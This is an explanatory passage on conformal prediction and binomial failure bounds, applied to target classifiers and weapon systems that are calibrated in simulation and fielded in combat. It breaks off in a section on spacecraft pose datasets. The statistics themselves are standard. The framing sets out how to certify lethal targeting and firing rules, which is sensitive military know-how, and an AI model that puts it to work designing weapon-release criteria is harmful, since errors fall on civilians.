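# Conformal and distribution-free failure bounds when calibration data come from simulation and deployment is combat

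## How conformal prediction works and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that attaches an error rate to the output of a predictive model, such as a neural network that classifies images. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s onwards. It works with any model and is "distribution-free", meaning the user need not assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. It returns a prediction set, such as "tank or armoured personnel carrier", instead of a single answer, and the user decides in advance how often that set may leave out the correct answer.

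Armed forces could use such a number but have trouble getting it, because labelled pictures of enemy vehicles in battle are scarce. A simulator can render thousands of them, each with the correct label. Suppose a developer calibrates a target classifier on rendered images and reports that its prediction sets miss the true class at most 10 percent of the time. The derivation below shows what that 10 percent still means when the classifier is used in combat. Only one step depends on the rendered and real images being alike.

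### From scores to a set of answers

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The "split" is between two bodies of data. The developer trains the model on one of them and keeps the other, the calibration set, entirely out of training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2023), in *Conformal Prediction*, give the recipe for an image classifier:

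1. Start with a trained classifier that gives every class a number between 0 and 1 for each image. These numbers (softmax outputs) add up to one and look like probabilities, but they may be badly wrong.
2. For each of the n calibration images, compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an answer fits the model's output. Here it is one minus the softmax output of the true class. A tank that gets 0.95 for "tank" scores 0.05; a tank that gets 0.10 for "tank" scores 0.90.
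3. Choose a target error rate α. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new image, work out the score that each class would have if it were the true one, and return all the classes whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 900.9, which rounds up to 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every class with a softmax output of at least 0.15. A clear side view of a tank might get 0.97 for "tank", so the set contains only that class. A vehicle half hidden by a wall might get 0.45 for "tank", 0.30 for "howitzer" and 0.18 for "bulldozer", so the set contains all three.

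For a quantity such as range or position, the usual score is the distance between the predicted and true values, and the prediction set is an interval around the prediction.

The coverage guarantee does not require an accurate classifier. Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true label. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random collections of labels, just large enough to contain the true label as often as required. A procedure that ignores the image, returning every class nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time, also has 90 percent coverage. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows how large the sets are.

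### The proof, and the step that needs exchangeability

Call the new image case 1,001, and consider the score of its true class.

Step 4 builds the prediction set so that it contains the true class exactly when this score is no larger than the threshold.

If a new score is no larger than the 901st smallest calibration score, at most 900 calibration scores are below it, so it ranks among the 901 smallest of all 1,001 scores. The converse also holds. Both follow from counting alone, so they are true of any 1,001 numbers, wherever they come from.

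The new score is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or 90.01 percent.

The last step requires exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if shuffling its order leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution have this property, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Without it, the new score need not be as likely to land at rank 1,001 as at rank 1. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves the general result that, under exchangeability, coverage is at least 1−α. If ties between scores never occur, it is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1).

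Now suppose the 1,000 calibration images come from a renderer and case 1,001 comes from a drone over a battlefield. The set can be constructed and the ranks counted as before, but the ranks are no longer equally likely, because the drone image comes from a different distribution. The set would still cover the next *rendered* image with probability 90.01 percent. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give this gap between simulation and reality as their example of how the assumption fails in practice in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for engineers of autonomous systems.

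Coverage can still hold when the rendered and real images are not exchangeable, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. Coverage in the field could even exceed 90 percent if the real cases were easier than the rendered ones. The proof also uses only the images' scores. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states the implication people normally rely on, that exchangeable data produce exchangeable scores, but exchangeable scores are enough by themselves. A rendered tank may differ from a photographed one in every pixel, and the 90 percent guarantee will still hold if the classifier's scores on the two kinds of image are exchangeable. This requires less than photorealism, but checking it takes real images with known answers, which the developer lacked in the first place.

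The guarantee can also fail when all the data come from the simulator. The developer must fix the score function before using the calibration data. If the model was trained on the calibration images, their scores will be too low compared with those of new images, and the threshold will be too low as well. Choosing between two trained models by their error on the calibration set also invalidates the guarantee, a point that Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise in their textbook. A programme makes this mistake if it compares classifiers on a simulated benchmark and then calibrates the best one on the same benchmark.

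### How many cases a small error rate needs

An error rate of 10 percent is a teaching example. Someone deciding whether to release a weapon would want a far smaller one, and under the rank formula a smaller error rate requires more calibration cases. Lindemann and colleagues show that a finite threshold needs at least (1−α)/α calibration cases, which is 9 for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001.

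To see why, suppose α = 0.001 and there are 998 calibration cases. The threshold should be the ⌈999 × 0.999⌉-th smallest score, which is the 999th and does not exist. By convention the threshold is then set to infinity, so the prediction set contains every class and the guarantee holds but is worthless. With 999 cases, the 999th smallest score exists and is the largest in the calibration set. A single mislabelled or highly unusual image can therefore determine the threshold for the whole system.

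Each tenfold cut in the error rate requires roughly ten times as many calibration cases. A simulator can produce them with more computing time. On a test range, every case is a physical trial with a real vehicle, so the trials soon become too expensive. This is much of the reason it is tempting to calibrate on rendered images.

### An average over calibration sets, and the one set in hand

The 90.01 percent guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over both the new case and the draw of the calibration set. Lindemann and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that locates two places through noisy sensors, at a target coverage of 95 percent. They repeated the test 500 times, each with a new calibration set and a new test case. Coverage over the repetitions was 96.3 percent with calibration sets of 100 cases, 94.7 percent with 500 and 95.7 percent with 1,000.

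An army calibrates once and then uses the same threshold on thousands of vehicles, so it wants to know the coverage of that particular threshold. This is the coverage conditional on the calibration set. It is random because the threshold is higher or lower depending on which calibration images are drawn.

For independent draws and scores without ties, the distribution of the coverage is known exactly. Each calibration score has a percentile in the true distribution of scores, and the percentiles of independent draws are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A threshold's coverage is its percentile, so the coverage of the 901st smallest of 1,000 scores has the same distribution as the 901st smallest of 1,000 independent uniform random numbers, which is Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 901/1,001, the same as the marginal coverage, and its standard deviation is a little under one percentage point.

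*Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) puts about 96 percent of this distribution between 0.88 and 0.92. The band is narrow, but close to half of all possible calibration sets give a true coverage somewhat below the advertised 90 percent. With 100 cases, the distribution is Beta(91, 10) and the standard deviation is about three points. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compares the same two sample sizes on synthetic data and finds that at 100 cases the marginal bounds no longer usefully indicate the coverage a particular system will achieve.

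*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the earlier version of the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, recommends 1,000 calibration cases as sufficient for most purposes. This looks optimistic for the error rates that matter in targeting. At α = 0.001, with the minimum of 999 calibration cases, coverage follows a Beta(999, 1) distribution. Even if the developer follows the procedure correctly and the data are perfectly exchangeable, the chance that the fielded system's true miss rate exceeds twice the target is 0.998 to the power 999, or about 13.5 percent.

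The remedy is to use a higher score as the threshold. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that coverage is at least 90 percent can compute from the Beta distribution which of the 1,000 scores to use, which is the 916th instead of the 901st. A simpler formula that Lindemann and colleagues quote adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the quantile level, where 1−δ is the confidence, and leads to the 940th. Both methods make the prediction sets larger. The guarantee is then that, with confidence 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the sets miss at most a share α of future cases. Bounds on the failure probability of a whole engagement take the same form.

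Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this stronger claim for independent draws from one distribution and note that exchangeability is not enough. A thousand frames cut from twenty simulated sorties are not independent, because neighbouring frames show the same vehicle in the same light. The real spread of coverage can therefore be far wider than Beta(901, 100) implies.

A marginal guarantee also averages over different kinds of cases. Suppose that 90 percent of the images show tanks, which the sets cover 95 percent of the time, and 10 percent show ambulances, which they cover 45 percent of the time. Overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, even though the sets miss the correct label for most ambulances. A developer who can list the groups in advance can obtain the guarantee for each group by computing separate thresholds, but each group then needs its own minimum number of calibration cases.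 No method can guarantee coverage for each individual image without returning uninformative sets.

### Losses other than a missed class

A prediction set either contains the truth or misses it, but in many military perception tasks error is a matter of degree. A detector searching a drone frame may find five of seven vehicles, and the natural measure of error is the share it missed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to such measures.

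Their set-up needs a dial, λ, that makes the system more cautious as it goes up. For the detector, a higher λ means marking objects on weaker evidence. It also needs a loss for each case that never rises as λ rises and never exceeds some limit B. The share of missed vehicles qualifies, with B = 1, since marking more objects can only reduce it. Write R(λ) for the average loss on the calibration set. The procedure picks the smallest λ for which

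n/(n+1) · R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the detector may miss an average of up to 9.91 percent of the vehicles on the calibration frames. This limit is 0.09 percentage points below α to allow for the unseen case. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

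The proof is similar to the rank argument. A developer who could also see the loss on the new case could pick the smallest λ that keeps the average of all 1,001 losses at or below α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss at that λ is at most α. The real developer cannot see the new loss and uses the worst value B in its place, so their λ is at least as high. Because a higher λ never raises the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

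Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical and everyday images. On gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images, 781 test images and α = 0.1, the share of polyp pixels missed averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. On a standard set of photographs of common objects, with 4,000 calibration images, the share of object classes missed averaged 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. Both averages are close to 0.1, but random splitting makes the calibration and test images exchangeable by construction, so the experiments do not test a detector that moves from rendered frames to real ones. They confirm the calculation only when exchangeability holds.

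The guarantee controls an average, so a detector that misses 10 percent of vehicles in expectation may find all of them in nine scenes and none in the tenth. The guarantee also requires an upper limit, B, on the loss, and a higher limit requires more calibration data. If planners count a missed truck as 1 and a missed missile launcher as 100, then B is 100. With α = 0.1, the term B/(n+1) alone exceeds α until the number of calibration cases, n, reaches 999, even for a detector that has never made an error.

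The third feature, monotonicity, is the hardest to satisfy in practice. Someone choosing targets cares about both missed threats and civilian vehicles wrongly marked as threats, and raising λ reduces the first but increases the second. For a loss that combines them, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, however small α is. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the worst value it takes at any more cautious setting. This has little practical value unless the loss was already nearly monotone, because the most cautious setting here marks every vehicle in sight as a threat.

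More recent work explores options between these positions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a variant that smooths the average loss and leaves the individual losses unchanged. The variant gives a lower risk curve, but its threshold rule drops the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyzes the original proof and finds that monotonicity serves only to make the choice of setting stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one case hardly changes it. That stability then controls the risk, so a developer who can establish it another way does not need monotonicity.

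### How deployment can differ from simulation

All of these guarantees fail when the calibration data and the deployment data have different distributions. What a developer can do about this difference, called distribution shift, depends heavily on its kind. Each case consists of an input x (the image) and a correct answer y (the class). Their joint distribution is the frequency of inputs times the probability of each answer given the input, p(x)p(y | x), or equivalently the frequency of answers times the distribution of inputs within each class, p(y)p(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the standard kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed while the other changes.

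In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the relation between input and answer stays the same, so a tank at dusk is still labeled a tank. Suppose 90 percent of the rendered images show clear daylight and 10 percent show dusk or dust, while at the front the two are equally common. If the prediction sets miss 8 percent of the daylight cases and 28 percent of the dusk or dust cases, the miss rate is the intended 10 percent in simulation but 18 percent at the front. The rate rises because hard cases are more common at the front, even though the classifier performs as well as before in each condition.

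Tibshirani and colleagues measured an effect of about this size using 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. They calibrated intervals for 90 percent coverage, then drew test cases with altered distributions of two of the five input variables. Over 5,000 trials, coverage averaged 90.2 percent on the unaltered test data and 82.2 percent on the altered data. The miss rate nearly doubled, even though noise depended on wing shape and airflow in the same way throughout.

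In label shift, the class frequencies change but the appearance of each class stays the same. A simulator may render equal numbers of tanks and buses, while a city road carries a hundred buses for every tank. If the miss rate is 4 percent for tanks and 16 percent for buses, the average is 10 percent in the simulator and about 16 percent in the city. Separate thresholds for each class help a good deal. Angelopoulos and colleagues observe in their textbook that coverage that holds within every class also holds under any change in the class frequencies, provided that the calibration set has enough examples of each class to keep the prediction sets small.

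Concept shift is a change in the relation between an input and its correct label. For example, a militia might start moving its fighters in the same white pickup trucks that local farmers drive. The images look as they did before, but the correct label for many of them is now "military". No amount of unlabelled footage from the front can reveal a pure concept shift, because the inputs have not changed. Detecting it requires new labels, so someone has to find out who was in the trucks.

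The last kind is loss of overlap, where deployment brings inputs that the simulator could never have produced. For example, a crew might weld a cage over its tank to protect it from drones, when no model in the simulator's library has a cage. The coverage theorems for known shifts in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues exclude this case because they require a finite likelihood ratio, which is how many times more frequent an input is in deployment than in simulation. The caged tank has zero frequency in simulation, so computing its ratio would mean dividing by zero.

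Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is undefined for inputs outside the simulator's range. The probability of an answer given an input has a definite value only where the input can occur, and elsewhere any value is equally consistent with the simulated distribution. It is therefore neither true nor false that the relation between image and label "stayed the same" for caged tanks. Chen and Xia's own measure pairs each real input with simulated inputs near it and compares the answers within the pairs, which remains meaningful when real and simulated inputs don't overlap. Their error bound based on this measure requires that the model's output and the loss change only gradually as the input changes.

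Whether overlap fails can depend on what counts as the input. If a renderer leaves out the noise of a particular infrared sensor, it may never produce an image that matches a real one pixel for pixel, and then the simulated and real images have no overlap in terms of pixels. The same two collections may overlap almost completely if each image is described only by vehicle type, range and light. But two images that share this coarser description can still differ in the noise that causes the classifier's errors, so the relation between description and score may differ between the simulator and the sensor.

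## Turning simulation runs into a bound on failure probability

A coverage guarantee applies to one image at a time, but the decision to field a weapon depends on how often whole engagements end in failure, such as a wrong target identification. An engagement may involve thousands of frames, a tracking filter, a route planner and a human operator, and nobody can write down a probability distribution for their combined behavior.

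*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) uses only the outcome of each simulator run. It treats the whole run, from its random starting conditions to its outcome, as a single draw of a random number. In the simplest case, the number is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it does not, and the failure probability q is the chance of drawing a 1. The method needs no model of the system. Frames within a run may depend on one another in any way, because only the outcome enters the calculation, but this also means that a run of 10,000 frames supplies only one data point.

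### The binomial bound

Suppose that n independent runs produce k failures. If the failure probability were q′, the chance of seeing k or fewer failures would be

Bin(k; n, q′) = Σ C(n, j) (q′)^j (1−q′)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. This chance falls as q′ rises. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which goes back to a 1934 paper by the two statisticians, is the largest q′ at which the chance is still at least δ. At any higher q′, so few failures would be too great a stroke of luck.

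With no failures, only the term (1−q′)^n remains, and setting it equal to δ gives a bound of 1 − δ^(1/n). If a developer simulates 3,000 engagements, sees no failures and chooses δ = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.10 percent. One failure would raise it to 0.16 percent, and ten failures to 0.56 percent. When no runs fail, the 95 percent bound is close to 3/n, so a bound of 0.01 percent requires about 30,000 runs without a failure.

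Let q be the true failure probability. The bound is below q only if the observed k is so small that Bin(k; n, q) is less than δ. Let k* be the smallest count for which Bin(k*; n, q) is at least δ. The bound is wrong only when k is at most k*−1, which has probability Bin(k*−1; n, q), and this is less than δ by the choice of k*. For example, a system that fails in 0.2 percent of engagements has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure.

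The 95 percent describes how reliably the procedure gives a valid bound. If many developers each ran 3,000 simulations and computed the bound, at most 5 percent of them would get a figure below their system's true failure probability. Claiming a 95 percent chance that this particular system's failure probability is below 0.10 percent would require a further assumption about how common good and bad systems are.

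Vincent and colleagues note that conformal prediction applied to outcomes of 0 and 1 reduces to this bound, and that no non-randomised method can improve on it. Some common alternatives do not keep their stated confidence. The "estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error" gives an upper limit of exactly zero when there are no failures. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also rejects the more careful Wilson interval, which can fall short of its stated confidence for probabilities near 0 and 1. In the 3,000-run example, the Wilson limit is 0.090 percent. A system with a true failure probability of 0.095 percent would complete all 3,000 runs without failure 5.8 percent of the time, and in each of those cases the Wilson limit would be below the true probability.

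### What the runs must be like

The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from one distribution and that the simulator exactly reproduces the randomness of the real deployment, including the starting conditions and any uncertain physical parameters. Vincent and colleagues concede that neither assumption ever holds exactly.

The developer can do much to make simulation runs independent. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) describe a test procedure for control policies that a buyer receives as black boxes. They reset the simulator before every run and draw a new starting state and new noise. They ran each policy 10,000 times at each of nine noise settings. Where no failure occurred, the upper bound on failure probability was 0.04 percent, with 90 percent confidence that the bounds for all nine settings hold together. To save effort, a developer might instead take 30 scenarios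 and run each with 100 different noise seeds. That design gives 3,000 runs but only 30 chances to meet an unusual scenario, and the binomial formula no longer applies.

Exactness is harder to achieve, and the same experiments show how much the results depend on it. One policy for a simulated car completed its task in all 10,000 runs with perfect sensing. When GS and colleagues added sensor noise scaled to 5 percent of each reading's range, it failed in 70 percent of runs. Each result is valid for its own simulator. The definition of failure also matters. With perfect sensing, the same policy broke its safety limit in 19.5 percent of runs, and a count of unfinished tasks would have missed these violations.

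Like coverage, the bound applies to an average over the whole mix of cases. If 1 percent of the 3,000 engagements involve an ambulance, the bound on the failure probability for that group is 9.5 percent, even when no failures occur.

Vincent and colleagues also derive bounds for an inexact simulator, but someone has to supply a limit on its error. The formulas apply equally to repeated trials of a physical system, though the cost of each trial is an obstacle.

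### Bounds on costs

Some outcomes are matters of degree, such as how far a munition lands from its aim point. The developer might want a distance that 99 percent of engagements stay within. To bound such a quantile at level τ, Vincent and colleagues use the k-th smallest of the n observed values, where k is the smallest index with Bin(k−1; n, τ) ≥ 1−δ. The same rule raised the conformal threshold from the 901st to the 916th of 1,000 scores.

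The proof is again a counting argument. The k-th smallest cost lies below the true quantile only if at least k runs have costs below it, and each run's cost does so with probability at most τ. For 3,000 runs, τ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the rule gives the 2,980th smallest cost, which is the 21st largest. The largest of the 3,000 costs is just enough to bound the 99.9th percentile, by the same calculation as in the zero-failure case.

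Unlike a quantile bound, a bound on the average loss depends on how bad the worst cases can be, so no formula can compute it from the observed losses alone. Suppose all 3,000 runs have a loss of 1, but one engagement in 100,000 has a loss of a billion. The true mean is about 10,000, yet a sample of 3,000 runs has a 97 percent chance of including no such engagement. A bound on the mean, or on the average of the worst few percent of cases, therefore requires a maximum possible loss known in advance. Developers sometimes create one by capping the loss function, but then the bound applies only to the capped loss.

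Even when the worst possible cost is known, the method of Vincent and colleagues gives a loose bound. It computes the average cost after replacing the costs of the lowest-cost runs, a share √(ln(1/δ)/2n) of the total, with the worst possible cost. For 3,000 runs and δ = 0.05, that share is 2.2 percent. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and no run fails, the method bounds the failure probability at 2.2 percent, while the binomial bound is 0.10 percent. For the average of the worst 1 percent of cases, the method gives nothing better than the worst possible cost until n reaches about 15,000.

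Vincent and colleagues checked all four bounds in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on three simulated bodies that walk, run or swim. They estimated the true values from 10,000 runs, then computed each bound 1,000 times from fresh sets of 100 runs with δ = 0.2. Every type of bound held at least 80 percent of the time, as guaranteed. The quantile and failure bounds were tight, and the other two were loose. Only the starting state was random, and the true values were estimated in the same simulator as the test runs, so the experiment confirms the formulas but doesn't test the assumption that the simulator is exact.

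### Acceptance tests, updates and the best of several versions

A buyer can turn the bound into an acceptance test by setting a limit on q and accepting the system only if the bound does not exceed that limit. A system whose true q exceeds the limit then passes with probability at most δ. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, observe that wrong acceptances are never more common than wrong bounds and may be rarer, because a bound can be too low even when the system meets the limit. A system that meets the limit can still be likely to fail the test. With a limit of 0.10 percent and 3,000 runs, for example, one failure is enough for rejection, so a system with a true failure probability of 0.05 percent is rejected 78 percent of the time.

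A developer whose system has just failed will want to test again, but repeated testing is the easiest way to get the statistics wrong. Suppose the developer has 20 versions of the software, each with a true failure probability just above 0.10 percent. Each version has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64 percent. If the developer picks that version and reports a bound of 0.10 percent, that bound is below the version's true failure probability.

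Vincent and colleagues show that the lowest of m independent bounds, each with confidence 1−δ, is guaranteed to hold only with probability (1−δ)^m. For 20 versions at 95 percent confidence, that probability is 36 percent. They correct for this by computing every bound with the smaller error rate 1 − (1−δ)^(1/m). In the example this rate is 0.26 percent, and the bound for a version with no failures in 3,000 runs rises from 0.10 to 0.20 percent. If all versions face the same random scenarios, their bounds are no longer independent and the developer should use δ/m, which here gives almost the same answer. The developer can instead choose the best-performing version first and then test it on 3,000 new runs, which gives a bound of 0.10 percent again if there are no failures.

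One test of the correction used 20 plans for turning an egg-shaped object in a simulated robot hand. Each plan was run 30 times with random friction and density, and the bound for the chosen plan was meant to hold 80 percent of the time. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound met that target, while the uncorrected bound fell short.

Software updates raise the same problem over time. If a developer finds a failure, patches the software and reruns the same 3,000 scenarios, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because the developer used the test data to choose the system. Tangri and Calliess explicitly forbid training or choosing a candidate with the data that will test it. Even with new runs for every update, the chances of a wrong acceptance add up if each test uses δ = 0.05. Tangri and Calliess therefore split a single lifetime allowance for wrong acceptances among the tests. The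 simplest version gives half to the first, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. They also replace the fixed-n bound with one that is valid at every sample size at once. The Clopper–Pearson bound lacks this property, so its stated confidence no longer holds if a developer sees a failure and keeps adding runs until the bound drops below the limit.

### Runs chosen by a search for failures

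Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so developers often search for failures instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to steer a simulation towards the most likely path to a failure. Such searches help developers find faults to fix, but their runs can't go into the binomial formula. If 40 of 3,000 searched runs fail, the rate of about 1.3 percent doesn't estimate the failure probability, because the search favours runs that fail. If none of the 3,000 fail, the formula's bound of 0.10 percent is still invalid, because the runs may all come from one small part of the scenario space. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that these methods tend to converge on a single failure. The runs are also not independent, since each depends on what earlier ones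 found. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this "adaptive bias".

Importance sampling can correct the estimate if the developer knows the probability with which the search picked each scenario. The developer weights each failure by its scenario's probability in the original mix divided by its probability under the search, so a failure that the search made 50 times more common counts as one fiftieth of a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) used such weights to estimate q from a failure search.

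Weighting the simulation runs can give a very unreliable estimate. In a driving simulation in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), 10,000 ordinary runs produced no crashes, so the estimated crash probability was 0 percent. A search that learned when to make the car's perception fail produced a crash in more than half its runs. A cruder search produced crashes even more often, but through sequences of errors about 10^69 times less likely than those the first search found. A few runs with very large weights dominated the cruder search's estimate.

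Weighted outcomes are no longer 0 or 1, so a bound on q needs a different formula. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a fraction a of the runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from the original mix, which keeps every weight at or below 1/(1−a). Their bound is the weighted average plus one term for its observed variance and another for the largest possible weight. In a simulated braking test, it approached the true failure probability faster than the binomial bound did as runs accumulated. At modest sample sizes, however, it can be much weaker. With 3,000 runs, a = 0.5 and 95 percent confidence, the last term alone is 0.57 percent, so if no run failed, the bound would be nearly six times the binomial one. For a system that hardly ever fails, a sensible approach is to search for failures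 first, fix those found and then compute the binomial bound from fresh random runs.

### Warning systems

A bound on q gives an overall rate but does not identify which engagements are about to go wrong. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) design an alarm to do this and limit the share of unsafe situations in which it does not sound. They write ε for this miss rate, which is unrelated to the shift margin with the same symbol.

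Their alarm uses a model to predict the next few seconds and scores how safe the predicted future looks, for example by the distance to the nearest car. The developer collects M past situations that turned out to be unsafe and notes the score each received. In a new situation, the alarm sounds unless the score is higher than about a fraction 1−ε of those M scores. If a new unsafe situation is exchangeable with the collected ones, then by the rank argument behind prediction sets, the probability that the alarm stays silent is at most ε + 1/(M+1).

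To guarantee a miss rate ε of 5 percent, the developer needs at least 20 unsafe examples, or roughly 1/ε. Luo and colleagues prove that if the developer has only M unsafe examples, fewer than this minimum, any alarm based on the ordering of the scores must sound in at least a share 1 − (M+1)ε of safe situations. With nine examples, that is at least half of them.

On recorded driving in Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within its limit and the false alarm rate was well below 1 percent. On simulated robot grasps with ε = 0.05, the alarm missed 5 percent of failures and sounded in 11 percent of successful grasps. As with prediction sets, the guarantee alone does not show that the system is useful. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random noise, the miss rate still met its limit, but the alarm sounded in 90 to 95 percent of successful grasps.

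Luo and colleagues contrast their 1/ε examples with the 1/ε² that a standard inequality requires for a guarantee with stated confidence. The real gap is smaller, because by the order-statistic bound, 59 unsafe examples are enough to set an alarm that, with 95 percent confidence, misses at most 5 percent of unsafe situations. The 20-example version gives only a marginal guarantee. Luo and colleagues argue that a marginal guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, better than the owner of a large fleet, who has to worry about many alarms failing together. An army has the same concern as the fleet owner.

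The examples in the driving tests pair a predicted future with what really happened, so a poor prediction model causes only false alarms. A military developer would need a few dozen recorded combat situations that went wrong. If the situations come from a simulator instead, the guarantee again depends on the simulator being accurate.

### A missed label, a component error and a failed mission

Test reports can easily confuse three events: a prediction set that misses the truth, a classifier error, and a mission failure. Suppose a drone's classifier returns the set "tank or bus" for a bus, with "tank" as its top answer. Conformal prediction counts this as a success because the set contains the truth, but the classifier's top answer is still wrong. The mission may still succeed, since an operator may look again before anyone fires. A mission can also fail when the classifier is right, for instance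 if a bus drives into the blast meant for a correctly identified tank. A rate of 1 percent for one of these events therefore implies nothing about the others unless something in the design connects them.

Suppose a firing rule lets the drone engage a vehicle only if the vehicle's prediction set is non-empty and contains only military classes. The drone can then mistake a bus for a target only when the set omits "bus", so the chance of this mistake per vehicle is at most the chance that the set omits the true label.

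However, the limit applies across all the vehicles the drone sees, and the drone fires at only a few of them. Suppose it sees 1,000 vehicles and the sets miss the truth for 1 percent, or ten. If only 20 sets are purely military, all ten misses could be among them, and half of the engagements would hit the wrong target even with coverage exactly as promised. The link between the miss rate and wrongful attacks is weaker still when the drone looks at the same vehicle repeatedly. If it examines a bus in 100 frames and any one of them can trigger an attack, a 1 percent miss rate per frame could mean anything from a 1 percent chance of attack to near certainty, depending on how the errors cluster.

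The link can also break because the system's actions change what it sees. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, studied a walking robot that detects chairs and plans a path around them. If a developer calibrates the detector on views from one set of paths, the calibrated detector causes the planner to choose different paths. The robot then sees different views, and the guarantee no longer holds. They avoid this by treating a whole room as one case. The room's nonconformity score is how far the detector's boxes must grow to enclose every chair from every viewpoint in a fixed sample. If the boxes are large enough and the planner keeps the robot out of space that might be occupied, the robot can't hit a chair. The collision rate is then no higher than the share of rooms where the boxes are too small, provided the chairs stay still and the robot knows its own position.

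They compared this whole-room calibration with a version that averages over viewpoints. In 100 simulated rooms, the averaged version exceeded its permitted rate of missed obstacles at every setting they tried. They then calibrated both versions in simulation for 85 percent safety and tested them on a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. The averaged version enlarged the boxes by 2 centimetres and hit a chair in half the trials. The whole-room version enlarged them by 73 centimetres and was safe in 90 percent. That is encouraging, but 30 trials are too few to confirm the 15 percent limit on the real robot, because three failures give a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 24 percent on the failure rate.

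Other designs use a mathematical model of the system to connect component errors to mission outcomes. *Interval POMDP Shielding* puts a Clopper–Pearson bound on each kind of perception error and divides the allowed chance of a wrong bound among them so that all the bounds hold together. A "shield" that blocks unsafe actions then accounts for every combination of error rates within those bounds. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal limits on perception error that vary with the system's state, and feeds them into a formal analysis of the system's motion. Both methods need a system model, which whole-engagement testing does not, but they let a developer who changes the detector measure its errors again without repeating every simulated engagement.

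## What happens when simulated calibration meets real sensors

All the bounds so far assume that the simulator matches the deployment. To measure how much reliability the bounds lose when the two differ, a researcher needs a model calibrated on renderings and a large set of labelled real images of the same object. Few such datasets exist for military vehicles. The best measurements come from spaceflight, where developers are just as short of labelled images.

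### A spacecraft known only from renderings

A spacecraft sent to inspect or repair a satellite has to work out the satellite's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. Nobody has thousands of labelled photographs of the satellite in orbit, so developers train on renderings. Stanford University and the European Space Agency published a dataset for testing how well this works, *Next Generation Spacecraft Pose Estimation Dataset (SPEED+)* (2021). It has 59,960 renderings of a small satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale mockup. In 6,740 of the photographs, the "lightbox" set, the light is diffuse, like sunlight reflected from the Earth. In the other 2,791, the "sunlamp" set, a lamp imitates direct sunlight and produces glare and hard shadows. Robot arms hold the camera and the mockup, and *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust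 Pose Tracking* (2022) reports that the recorded poses are accurate to the level of millimetres and thousandths of a degree.

This is a fair stand-in for an enemy vehicle in some respects. The model is trained only on renderings of a metal object, made from a computer model of its shape, and then tested on photographs of the real object under light that the renderer handles badly. Distances to the target have similar distributions in the renderings and the photographs, so any loss in performance comes from appearance, not harder viewpoints.

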